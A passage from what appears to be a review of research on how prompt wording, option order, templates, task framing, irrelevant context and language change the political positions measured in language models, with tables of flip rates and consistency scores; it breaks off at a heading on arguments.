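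A shift of one point often leaves an answer on the same side of neutral. Flip rates for single rewrites range from 0 to 27 per cent, but that range includes two kinds of error. A flip is a change of sides when the rewrite keeps the meaning, but when the rewrite reverses the meaning, Huang and colleagues count a flip if the model fails to change sides. Rewrites that reversed the meaning had the higher rates, so the 27 per cent does not measure how often neutral rewording changes an answer.

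They also tested pairs of rewrites on the same statement, and those results can be separated. Each range in the table shows the lowest and highest flip rates among the combinations in that row.

| Combined rewrites | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grammatical changes, same meaning | 12.6–16.1% | 0–1.9% | 6.8–16.7% | 0–3.1% |
| A grammatical change and a reversal | 28.3–37.3% | 10.0–33.0% | 21.7–48.3% | 8.3–28.6% |
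| Two reversals, original meaning restored | 32.6% | 8.8% | 25.4% | 6.5% |

Two changes together generally caused more flips than one, so the first row gives a rough upper limit on how often a single rewrite that keeps the meaning flips a clear answer. That limit is about one in six for the 4B models and one in thirty for the larger ones.

The larger models score better partly because the score excludes every pair with an unclear stance. Gemma 3 4B nearly always took a clear stance. Gemma 3 12B did so in slightly more than half of cases, and Qwen3 14B in 40 to 56 per cent, so the score excludes many more of their pairs.

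### Reversing the meaning

All four models failed more often on reversals than on grammatical changes. Qwen3 4B failed to reverse its answer in nearly half of the clear pairs that combined a negation with a wh-cleft. Some failures may be reasonable, because a person can reject both a proposal and its negation, but that can hardly explain why the failure rate is so much higher than for the other rewrites.

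The last row of the table shows a harder test of neutral rewording, in which an opposite is negated. This produces phrases such as "should not be unable to request", which keep the original meaning. Gemma 3 4B changed sides on 32.6 per cent of these, about twice its worst rate for two grammatical changes. People also find double negatives difficult, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary paraphrases, but it does suggest avoiding variants that add negatives.

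Huang and colleagues also give shifts in scale points for single reversals, but these are hard to interpret. They don't state whether they inverted the answers to reversed statements before comparing them. If they didn't, a model that correctly moved from 6 to 2 would receive a large shift score even though its answers were consistent.

### Rewording the instructions

Kamal and colleagues kept the questions and mostly changed the text around them. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The table shows the average consistency ratio for each of their seven kinds of change.

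| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical substitution | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
| Logical equivalent | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Spelling noise | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Label substitution | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Format variation | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option shuffling | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |

Averaged over the seven rows, consistency is 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. Most of that difference comes from changes to the layout and the answer options. For the first four rows alone, the averages are 0.94 and 0.92. Paraphrasing the instructions gives a consistency of 0.913 for both types of question combined, and it reduces consistency on opinions more than swapping or misspelling words does. Rupprecht and colleagues found much the same order when they changed the questions themselves.

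Kamal and colleagues also argue that the kind of prompt change matters more for opinions than for facts. Their averages support this, but the statistical tests they cite for the six question sets are the same as those for Gemma alone. Qwen doesn't fit the pattern, because the kind of change had its strongest statistical effect on ARC, a set of factual questions, and its weakest on the Political Compass Test.

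*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* reworded the instructions for voting on real motions. Smaller models occasionally changed their vote, while the votes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable. Some rewordings made the prompt more or less assertive, so a few of the changed votes may be due to tone rather than neutral rewording.

### Reordering and relabelling the options

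How a prompt presents the answer options often matters more than how it words the question. Kamal and colleagues found that replacing the letters A to D with other labels reduced consistency on opinions to 0.771, compared with 0.888 for paraphrased instructions. They matched each new label to its original option before comparing answers.

The figure for shuffled options is more doubtful. Consistency fell to 0.407 across all questions and 0.328 on opinion questions, while random answers to a four-option question would average 0.42 over ten variants. The comparison isn't exact because the opinion questionnaires use scales of different lengths, but a score this low suggests a mechanical pattern in the answers.

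Two opposite patterns could produce a ratio this low. Suppose "agree" appears once in each of four positions. A model that always picks the second option chooses four different answers, for a ratio of 0.25. A model that always picks "agree" is perfectly consistent, but it gives four different letters, so a researcher who compares letters would also calculate 0.25. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer after shuffling "when one exists", so it is unclear what they did for opinion questions. The 0.485 for factual questions also seems low, since a model that knows an answer should usually find it in any position. Until they clarify how they compared shuffled answers, 0.407 is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

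Rupprecht and colleagues provide better evidence that the order of options matters, though it did not always matter more than wording. Reversing the options disrupted answers more than paraphrasing did in four of their nine models, less in three and equally in two. All nine favoured the last option. When the first option was moved to the end, the models chose it more often, by anywhere from 5 per cent to more than twentyfold for Llama 3.1 8B. The three simulated voters in Pennsylvania whose answers changed with the order of the candidates' names likewise gave Harris more support when her name came second.

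The reversal also moved "don't know" from last place to first. Qwen2.5 7B's share of "don't know" and unusable answers fell from 40 to 8 per cent overall, and from 91 to 34 per cent on questions about elections. Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that the model may have restrictions on sensitive topics. If so, those restrictions depended heavily on where "don't know" appeared in the list. But for Llama 3.2 1B, the same share rose from 15 to 28 per cent.

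Changes in wording and order can also reinforce each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro was fully robust on 55 per cent of questions after paraphrasing and on 69 per cent after the order was reversed. If the two changes acted independently, it would have been fully robust to both on about 38 per cent of questions, but the actual figure was 24 per cent. A crossed design, which runs every wording in both orders, would reveal this interaction.

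Ceron and colleagues found a weaker effect when they swapped the two labels in their templates. Their models mostly kept the same stance, except for Llama 2 7B, whose results depended heavily on the template. The effect may be weaker partly because there are fewer positions to favour with only two options.

### Which answers move

An average can't show whether every question is slightly sensitive to wording or a few are very sensitive. Alhetelah and Ahmad's ratio of 0.90 would result if, on half of the questions, one of the five paraphrases got a different answer from the other four, or if the answers split three to two on a quarter of the questions, with no change on the rest in either case.

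The evidence suggests that rewording changes the answers to some questions much more than others. Röttger and colleagues found that their ten templates had substantial effects, but mainly on a subset of the Political Compass propositions. In *The Generation Gap*, 44 per cent of the questions received the same answer under all eight prompts, while for about 20 per cent no single answer was given under even half of the prompts.

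The typical shifts that Huang and colleagues report could hide the same pattern, because the calculation squares each difference, which gives large movements extra weight. For example, Gemma 3 4B's shift of 1.11 points under passive wording could come from one statement in thirteen moving by four points while the others did not move.

The unevenness is probably because a model is close to undecided on some items. Someone who wants to know a model's position on one policy needs the results for that item. Even if the model's answers are 90 per cent consistent on average, its answer to that item may change easily with the wording.

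### Larger and newer models

Within a model family, larger models were usually more consistent. Among the four Llama models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested, the share of questions whose answers stayed consistent under paraphrasing rose from 2 per cent for the smallest to 66 per cent for the largest, although the smaller models' random variation exaggerates the difference. Size is a much weaker predictor of consistency across families. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored within two points of Gemini 1.5 Pro on paraphrases, and Llama 3 70B was one of the two least consistent models in Alhetelah and Ahmad's test.

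Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training methods and reasoning design matter more than model size. They may be right, but their comparison can't establish this, because they tested one model from each of five companies, and three of those companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) don't disclose their models' sizes.

How consistent GPT-3.5 appears depends heavily on the test. It was the most stable across templates of the models Ceron and colleagues tested, and it was highly stable on parliamentary motions. On Alhetelah and Ahmad's paraphrased questions, however, it was one of the two least consistent models. The name "GPT-3.5" covers several versions, which may account for some of the difference.

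None of these results comes from a named model released in 2026. Ceron and colleagues used Llama 2 and others of its generation, and Rupprecht and colleagues used models from 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were major commercial models in early 2025, but newer ones have replaced them. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 also date from 2025, and Huang and colleagues chose versions small enough to run on their own equipment. Kamal and colleagues published in July 2026 but name only the model families, so even the generation is uncertain. These flip rates may not apply to the systems people use now, which may be steadier under paraphrasing but still sensitive to the order of the options.

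## Whether a model's overall political position survives rewording

Most published claims about a model's politics are based on an overall result, such as a point on the political compass, a partisan score, or the party whose votes the model matches most often. This result can stay the same even when many of the individual answers change, and it can also shift substantially when one word in the template changes.

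### Ten templates and two models

Röttger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B all 62 Political Compass propositions under each of their ten near-identical templates and calculated the coordinates for each one. Both axes run from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). The table shows, for each model, the two templates whose results were furthest apart.

| Model | Opening of the template | Economic | Social |
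|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive" | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion on" | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | "What is your perspective on" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | "How do you perceive" | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Each model moved by about three points, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the quiz's website placed them before the 2020 election. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten templates.

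GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing depending on the template on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

The "perceive" template produced one of the extremes for both models. It is probably the weakest paraphrase of the ten, because "how do you perceive this proposition" could be asking how someone understands it rather than whether they agree. Both ranges would be smaller without that template, though the table can't show by how much.

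### Removing the forced choice

All of these answers came from a prompt that told the model to pick one of the four options "or I will lose my job". Röttger and colleagues used this wording because it got a usable answer every time from Mistral and 98.4 per cent of the time from GPT-3.5.

When the researchers listed the options without telling the model to choose, four of the ten models tested gave no usable answers, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave only one. GPT-3.5 therefore has a compass position only because it was told to choose. The model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option 75.8 per cent of the time. Of 100 unusable answers the researchers read, 95 stressed the model's inability to hold an opinion. Sixty-three argued both sides, 22 argued one side, and only six were refusals.

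How a prompt pressures a model to choose an answer can also determine whether the model gets a score. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The two versions of GPT-4 gave few or no usable answers under any of the four instructions.

In a last experiment, the researchers dropped the list of options and had GPT-3.5 and Mistral write a blog post, answer a reporter or speak in some other setting, while still telling them to take a clear stance. The majority answer across ten such prompts reversed the majority across the ten multiple-choice templates on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement. Most of those that affected the social score made the model look more libertarian, and about two-thirds of those that affected the economic score made it look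 more right-wing.

This changed the format and situation rather than neutrally rewording the questions, but it shows that many answers can move together, which matters a great deal for a total score.

### Why a total can hold while answers flip

Suppose a model answers 62 equally weighted items, with 44 answers on the left and 18 on the right. If a left answer counts as −1 and a right answer as +1, its average score is (18 − 44)/62 = −0.42. If a rewording then flips 12 answers, the effect on the score depends on how many flip from left to right and how many from right to left.

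| Direction of the 12 flips | Left answers | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewording | 44 | 18 | −0.42 |
| Six each way | 44 | 18 | −0.42 |
| Eight to the right, four to the left | 40 | 22 | −0.29 |
| All 12 to the right | 32 | 30 | −0.03 |

If the researcher reworded every item separately, there is little reason for the flips to favour one side. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, a split of eight to four or more uneven would happen about 39 per cent of the time, and an eight-to-four split would leave the model clearly on the left. There is only a 1 in 4,096 chance that all 12 would go to the right. But a new template can easily move all 12 to the right, because it changes the prompt for every item at once.

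More generally, let $d_i$ be the change in the score for item $i$, and split it into a part $s$ that all items share and a part $e_i$ specific to that item. The change in the average over $n$ items is

$$\bar{d} = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

If the item-specific parts are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the second term has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose $\sigma$ is one point on a seven-point scale, roughly the size of the larger shifts that grammatical rewriting causes. With 62 items, these effects typically move the average by $1/\sqrt{62} \approx 0.13$ points. A shared shift of half a point moves the average by half a point regardless of the number of items.

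#### The compass cancels less than 62 items suggest

The Political Compass doesn't weight its items equally. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item, and the social score by an average of 0.47 for a social item. Only 18 items count towards the economic score, so changes to individual answers have less chance to cancel out. Completely random answers would give the economic score a standard deviation of about 2.0 points and the social score one of about 1.2.

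These weights allow a rough estimate of how much of GPT-3.5's movement was in the same direction. If the 23 propositions with contradictory answers were spread evenly over the quiz, about 16 of them affected the social score. Treating the four options as evenly spaced, a step from "disagree" to "agree" on a social item is worth about 0.16 points. Sixteen such steps in random directions would typically move the score by 0.6 points, or perhaps 1.4 after allowing for the fact that the two templates compared were the most distant of ten. Sixteen steps in the same direction would move it by 2.5 points, the change Röttger and colleagues observed.

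The match is partly coincidence, since changes between "disagree" and "strongly disagree" also affect the score. But it suggests that the template shifted many answers in the same direction.

#### Agreeing more is not the same as moving right

A template can also make a model more inclined to agree with any statement. If half the items are left-wing and half are right-wing, the extra agreement adds equally to both sides and the total score does not change.

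Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built this protection into their score. For the left-wing statements and the right-wing statements separately, they counted the answers that agreed ($A$), disagreed ($D$) or were neutral ($N$), and calculated

$$B = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}.$$

A model that agrees with everything has the same $B$ on both sides and scores zero. The measure can't remove a template effect that makes the model agree more with left-wing statements in particular.

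The economic half of the compass is balanced in the same way, but the social half isn't. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a model that chose "strongly disagree" every time would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36, well into authoritarian territory, on the social one. The sign of the social score looks wrong, because a libertarian would reject most of the social propositions, such as "The most important thing for children to learn is to accept discipline", so constant disagreement ought to count as libertarian. The shift towards disagreement in the open-ended answers of GPT-3.5 and Mistral did mostly have that effect. Whichever sign is correct, a model can score more than four points from the centre on the social axis by giving the same answer to every proposition.

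A tendency to vote in favour can also distort measures of party similarity. A model that votes for every motion agrees most with whichever party votes for the most motions. If a more assertive prompt produces more votes in favour, it could therefore change which party the model is closest to without any change in the model's politics.

### Left or right

Whether a model leans left or right is usually the most stable part of the result, at least for models trained to follow instructions.

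Faulborn and colleagues tested this with 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. They used each statement in its original form, in a paraphrase written by GPT-4, and in a form rewritten to express the opposite political view. They presented each version with nine different openings and once without an opening, and ran every prompt three times on 11 models, for a total of 88,110 answers. Nearly all the answers were free text, which a trained classifier labelled.

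None of the seven instruction-tuned models scored right of center under any opening, although GPT-3.5's score varied a good deal and GPT-4 was almost neutral when asked for its opinion. Some openings weren't neutral rewordings. One told the model that the user "would be really happy" to have its opinion, and another asked whether the statement was true. The models still leaned left under these openings, which strengthens the result. The comparison covers only the openings, so it doesn't show how much the GPT-4 paraphrases changed the scores.

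The four base models sat near the centre, and the prompt's opening could change whether they were left-wing or right-wing. The base version of Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing after "Please respond to the provided statement." Part of this may be noise, because the researchers discarded about a third of all answers when the classifier wasn't confident about them, and the base models produced many of these unusable answers.

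A larger study found the same contrast between base and instruction-tuned models. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models questions from a large survey of American voters and placed the models and the voters on one partisan scale. With the prompt "Pretend you are a U.S. voter", every model on the scale was on the Democratic side. In the three model families where they compared base and instruction-tuned versions, the base models were mostly near the centre and the tuned ones were close to the average strong Democrat.

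The researchers then tried five other framings on 92 survey questions. Three kept the voter role and changed the wording, such as from "pretend" to "imagine". The fourth dropped the role, and the fifth asked the model to answer "as an LLM". They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the answers to the original prompt, and reported averages for the 33 models that took a position on at least half of the questions under every framing.

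| Framing | Average kappa with the original |
|---|---|
| Voter role, reworded | about 0.7 |
| No role | about 0.7 |
| "As an LLM" | above 0.6 |

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the positions are "essentially invariant" to the verb in the prompt. A kappa of 0.7 doesn't support that for individual answers. If a model supported half of the proposals and opposed the other half, a kappa of 0.7 would mean that about 14 of its 92 answers changed. Little of this change is likely to be chance, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a median kappa above 0.95 on a related measure.

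The claim about overall positions may still be right, since 14 changes in mixed directions would barely move a partisan score. But kappa doesn't measure the direction of a change, so showing that the scores are stable would require recalculating them under each framing. The average also leaves out ten models, some of which refused to take positions when addressed as an LLM.

Votes on real motions allow tests with many more items. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* had models vote on 2,701 Dutch and 10,584 Norwegian motions, and repeated the votes with paraphrased voting instructions. It also placed the models on the scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economic and social issues. To do this, the researchers worked out how parties' votes relate to their ratings and applied that relationship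 to the models' votes.

Some of the smaller models changed individual votes, but the overall placements and the pattern of agreement with parties stayed consistent. The models remained closer to left-wing parties than to right-wing ones. Averaging over 2,701 motions reduces effects specific to one motion about 6.6 times more than averaging over 62 items does, and averaging over 10,584 reduces them about 13 times more. But the researchers reworded the instructions, which apply to every motion, so the number of motions can't explain all of the stability. The shared effect of these paraphrases must also have been small compared with the distance between the left-wing and right-wing parties. A third set of motions, from Spain, gave a similar political pattern, but the researchers didn't test paraphrases on it.

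A narrower claim, such as the paper's description of the models as centre-left, would be less secure. The Dutch placements range from about 4 to 6 on an economic scale from 0 to 10, so the models fall on both sides of the midpoint. A template effect of half a point could move some of them across the midpoint while leaving them far from the parties on the right.

### The exact position

Rewording changes a model's exact coordinates much more than the direction in which it leans. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested four small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B) with ten templates based on those of Röttger and colleagues. They combined each template with eight settings for how the model picks its words, including two temperatures, and tested whether the average score differed between templates by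 more than the settings could explain.

The template had a statistically significant effect on the economic score of all four models. It affected the social score only in Gemma. Temperature made almost no difference to either score, so repeating one template at several temperatures is a weak test of whether the scores are stable.

Falcon and Mistral have exactly the same test statistic and p-value for the social score, which may be a copying error. The p-values are also probably too small, because the test treats the eight runs of a template as separate evidence even if they are nearly identical. Even a statistically significant effect may be small.

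The researchers repeated the test on another quiz, 8 Values, which gives four scores. They report that the template affected every score in every model, although their table shows no significant effect on two of Falcon's scores. The effect on the other 14 scores was significant.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* varied far more of the prompt at once. For each of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, the researchers sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, introductory text, answer labels, option order and other features. Averaged over these combinations, most models leaned left and libertarian. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the coordinates.

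This test mixes neutral rewording with other changes. The five instructions include a role-play and a demand for an immediate answer, and one of the introductory texts tells the model to accept the statement's premise without applying a safety filter. The test also provides little evidence about how these features interact, because its 300 combinations are a small sample of the possible ones.

The study shows that a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model is moderate. Because it balanced the order of the answer options, a model that always picks the option in the same place in the list scores at the centre of the compass, as does a model that answers at random. The smallest model tested scored at the centre.

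A score near zero is also weak evidence of a political lean. Random answers would often produce a score as far from zero as GPT-3.5's economic score of −1.5 under the "perceive" template. A left-wing lean is believable because the model also scored on the left under the other nine templates.

### Differences between models

Comparing two models under the same template removes some of the problem. If the template shifts both by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. Write $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the models' average scores over all reasonable templates, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the shifts that one particular template causes. The measured gap is then

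$$(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (s_A - s_B),$$

so the comparison is safe only when the two shifts are nearly equal.

Comparisons between models are often unreliable when they use a single template. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues also trained their four models further on eight sets of text, ranging from film reviews to political news, and compared the results with the originals. For Gemma and Mistral, the effect of the extra training on both compass scores depended significantly on the template, so a researcher using only one could overestimate or underestimate how far the training had moved the model. Each comparison was between versions of the same model, and there is little reason to expect unrelated models to respond to a template more similarly.

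Comparing scores from different papers is even less reliable, because the templates usually differ as well. With the template "How do you perceive", Mistral's economic score was 4.5 points to the left of GPT-3.5's. If one paper had tested GPT-3.5 with "State your opinion on" and another had tested Mistral with "What is your perspective on", their scores would have differed by only 0.4 points.

Rankings depend on many such gaps, including small ones. Faulborn and colleagues ranked their 11 models once with the Political Compass and once with the World Values Survey. They compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.60 for cultural issues and 0.71 for economic ones. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so about 11 pairs changed order on cultural issues and eight on economic ones. The two questionnaires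 differ in content as well as wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

In a more dramatic case from the study of 43 models, GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative and Phi 3.5 MoE among the most liberal when the models played members of Congress voting on bills. When they played voters answering a survey, the two switched places. The role, the questions and the scale had all changed, so this isn't a wording effect either. But which of two models is more liberal can evidently change with the task.

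No study here tests a full ranking under strictly neutral rewording, so it is unclear how many places a model would typically move. The three-point shifts in GPT-3.5 and Mistral suggest that a gap of a point or less between two models on the compass means little unless it keeps the same sign under several templates. The claim that an instruction-tuned model leans left is much better supported if the model's score is further from the centre than the templates can move it.

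## What a stable result does and does not show

If a model gives the same answer to every variant of a statement, and the variants mean the same thing, then the answer doesn't depend on the differences in wording that were tested. That holds for the items, variants, model version and settings in the test. The result therefore didn't come from an unlucky choice among the tested phrasings.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models a paraphrased version of an 18-item questionnaire about how people see the world, ten times each. The 32 average scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the published wording and differed from them by an average of 0.15 scale points. The scores therefore don't depend on the questionnaire's exact words, which the models may have seen in training. Different questions about the same beliefs could still produce different scores.

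Answers are rarely identical across variants, so a claim of stability needs a tolerance. Kunievsky and Evans show how a tolerance limits the wording variance. Let $X$ and $X'$ be the model's average answers to two randomly chosen wordings of an item. If no two wordings differ by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}E\big[(X - X')^2\big] \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

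With a tolerance of half a point on the answer scale, the wording variance can't exceed 0.125. A researcher can check this only for the wordings tested.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Lunardi and colleagues that consistent answers to paraphrases may indicate a genuine ideological leaning. But a model can also answer consistently without responding to what a statement proposes.

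### Stable answers without a stance

Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Version | Statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The government should raise the minimum wage." | Agree |
| Paraphrase | "The government should increase the minimum wage." | Agree |
| Paraphrase | "The minimum wage ought to be raised by the government." | Agree |
| Paraphrase | "The government ought to make the minimum wage higher." | Agree |
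| Negation | "The government should not raise the minimum wage." | Agree |

The model scores perfectly across the original statement and its paraphrases, with a consistency ratio of 1 and a flip rate of 0. But it also agrees with the statement's negation. Accepting both seems incoherent, so the model's agreement is not evidence of its position on the minimum wage.

Two simple scores separate the model's response to content from its tendency to agree. Let $a$ be the probability that the model agrees with the statement, averaged over the paraphrases, and $n$ the probability that it agrees with the negation:

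$$\text{response to content} = a - n, \qquad \text{tendency to agree} = a + n - 1.$$

The model in the table has $a = n = 1$, so it scores 0 for content and 1 for agreement. A model that supports the increase and understands both versions has $a = 1$ and $n = 0$, so it scores 1 for content and 0 for agreement. A model that always disagrees scores 0 for content and −1 for agreement. All three are perfectly stable under paraphrasing. One item is too few to diagnose a model, so it is better to average these scores over a whole questionnaire. The content average should use the absolute value of $a - n$, because support for some proposals would otherwise cancel opposition to others.

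People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10 per cent for this effect. The paper criticises an earlier test on language models for adding phrases such as "wouldn't you agree" to its questions, because such negative phrasing can itself influence people's answers. The reversed statement should therefore be as plain as the original.

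The reversed question should also be a real opposite of the original. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 political issues, then asked again with each question reversed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek kept their stance on all 24, which is good evidence that they weren't just agreeing with whatever the question suggested. But one of the pairs was "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" and "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", and someone can consistently answer yes to both.

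A model that always refuses also looks stable if the scoring program treats a refusal as an answer. Counting the substantive answers exposes this, unless the software has recorded refusals as neutral answers. The program used in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) originally recorded unreadable replies this way. Correcting the error changed the paper's main averages by at most 0.124 percentage points, because few replies were affected. With a model that often refused, the same error would have produced long runs of identical neutral answers.

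A model can also choose the middle of the scale almost every time. When Bućan and colleagues gave seven models 70 political statements without any ideological instructions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 6.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 81.6 per cent for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Imagine a model that is neutral on the same 81.6 per cent of items every time and picks at random among the other four options on the rest. Its answers to two variants would still match on

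$$0.816 + 0.184 \times 0.25 = 0.862,$$

or 86 per cent of items, even though every non-neutral answer was random. Calculating stability separately for the non-neutral items exposes this. It also helps to include a few statements on which neutrality would be odd, such as "Women should be allowed to vote." A model that picks the middle there is probably not weighing the arguments on the other items either.

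A test with too few answer options can hide a real shift. If rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the most common answer is still "yes". Researchers can detect the change by repeating each prompt enough times to estimate the probability, or by using a finer scale. Huang and colleagues measured a flip rate of zero in Gemma 3 12B for at least one rewrite, although each of their grammatical rewrites typically moved its answers by at least half a point on a seven-point scale.

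Finally, the variants may be too similar to reveal instability. The models that Kamal and colleagues tested were much steadier under word swaps than under changes of layout, so a test with only word swaps would have overstated their stability. To check for this, a researcher can run the variants on a model already known to be sensitive to wording. If its answers don't change either, the variants are probably too similar.

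### Why steadier models may only be more neutral

A stability score should appear beside a measure of how much the model's answers change when an item's meaning changes. Variance between items isn't enough, because a model could respond only to the topic, agreeing with every statement about welfare and disagreeing with every statement about prisons. Its answers would vary a lot between items, and only testing reversed versions of the statements would show that it misses a "not".

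This matters most when comparing small and large models. Larger models flip less often, but in Huang and colleagues' experiment they also gave more neutral answers and distinguished less between policies. The table uses the experiment's published figures for two kinds of rewrite to compare the variance due to wording with the variance between items.

| Measure | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
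|---|---|---|---|---|
| It-cleft: wording variance | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| It-cleft: item variance | 2.29 | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| It-cleft: wording / item | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Passive: wording variance | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Passive: item variance | 2.25 | 1.36 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Passive: wording / item | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

With it-clefts, the larger Gemma model has 45 per cent less wording variance than the smaller one, but also 44 per cent less item variance, so it is no steadier relative to how strongly it distinguishes policies. With passives, the larger model's ratio of wording variance to item variance is half the smaller model's, so it does look more robust to that change.

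Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. If so, their neutral answers could be an improvement. But developers may also have trained them to avoid taking sides, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the answers alone. In Bućan and colleagues' experiment, neutral answers fell from an average of 37.9 per cent to 1.9 per cent when the prompt assigned the models a radical left-wing economic outlook. This drop shows that those models could use the rest of the scale and that their neutrality depended on the instructions.

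### Changes other than rewording

Even a model that understands every statement and answers all its paraphrases alike may change its answers when something else in the prompt changes.

#### The surrounding task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. The models chose while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task. The researchers compared each model's country rankings between every pair of tasks. They also tested paraphrases and different temperatures on Llama 3.3 70B.

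| Change | Statistically significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The significance threshold was 5 per cent, so chance alone could explain the temperature result. If the comparisons were independent, chance would also produce three or more significant results out of 30 nearly one time in five. A researcher who tested only paraphrases could therefore have called this model's preferences stable.

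The shares show how often the researchers detected a difference, not how large it was. The researchers tested paraphrases on only one model, but the effect of the task also appeared in other models. Across all five models, 37 per cent of the task comparisons were significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most, with 33 of 60.

In this experiment, asking the bare question, with no task, gave results toward one end of the range. All five models ranked countries in the Global North higher in this setting than they did on average across the settings. Most political tests use a bare question, so their results may not reflect a model's underlying view.

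Trhlik and colleagues also had the models choose between pairs of 50 outcomes, including saving lives, receiving money and changes to an AI system. The overall rankings were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three tasks.

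#### Irrelevant text

In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) tested whether irrelevant text changes a model's political answers. They placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each Political Compass proposition, using articles about everyday objects, kinds of music and US presidents. For each paragraph, they combined ten templates with four instructions that pressed the model to take a stance, which gave 40 compass scores.

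In their main results, a paragraph about tables moved the economic score 1.19 points to the right, one about bottles moved it 1.07 points and one about cups 1.02. A paragraph about Donald Trump moved it 5.25 points. In the same analysis, the estimated variance between templates was 0.647, so two templates typically differed by $\sqrt{2 \times 0.647} \approx 1.1$ points. The paragraph about tables therefore had about as much effect as switching templates.

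The shifts are averages over all ten templates, so adding more templates to a test without such a paragraph would not have revealed them.

The evidence comes from small models. Paragraphs about objects had little effect on the Mistral models. The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal mechanism removed, because the original took no clear stance in about 35 per cent of its answers. When the original did take a stance, the modified version took the same side 84 per cent of the time, so its results may not all hold for the original.

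#### The language of the question

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between answers to differently worded questionnaires. But GPT-3.5's economic score on the paraphrased questionnaire differed by about 2.6 points between languages in two of the three comparisons.

Alali and colleagues tested seven models in other languages. Translation changed the stance in 30 of 126 combinations of model and issue, or 24 per cent. Turning the question around in English changed it in 15 of 168, or 9 per cent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek, which kept every stance when the question was turned around, changed six and seven stances after translation. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of language, because seven issues were tested in two languages and a change in either counted. The machine translations may also have introduced small differences in meaning.

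#### Arguments

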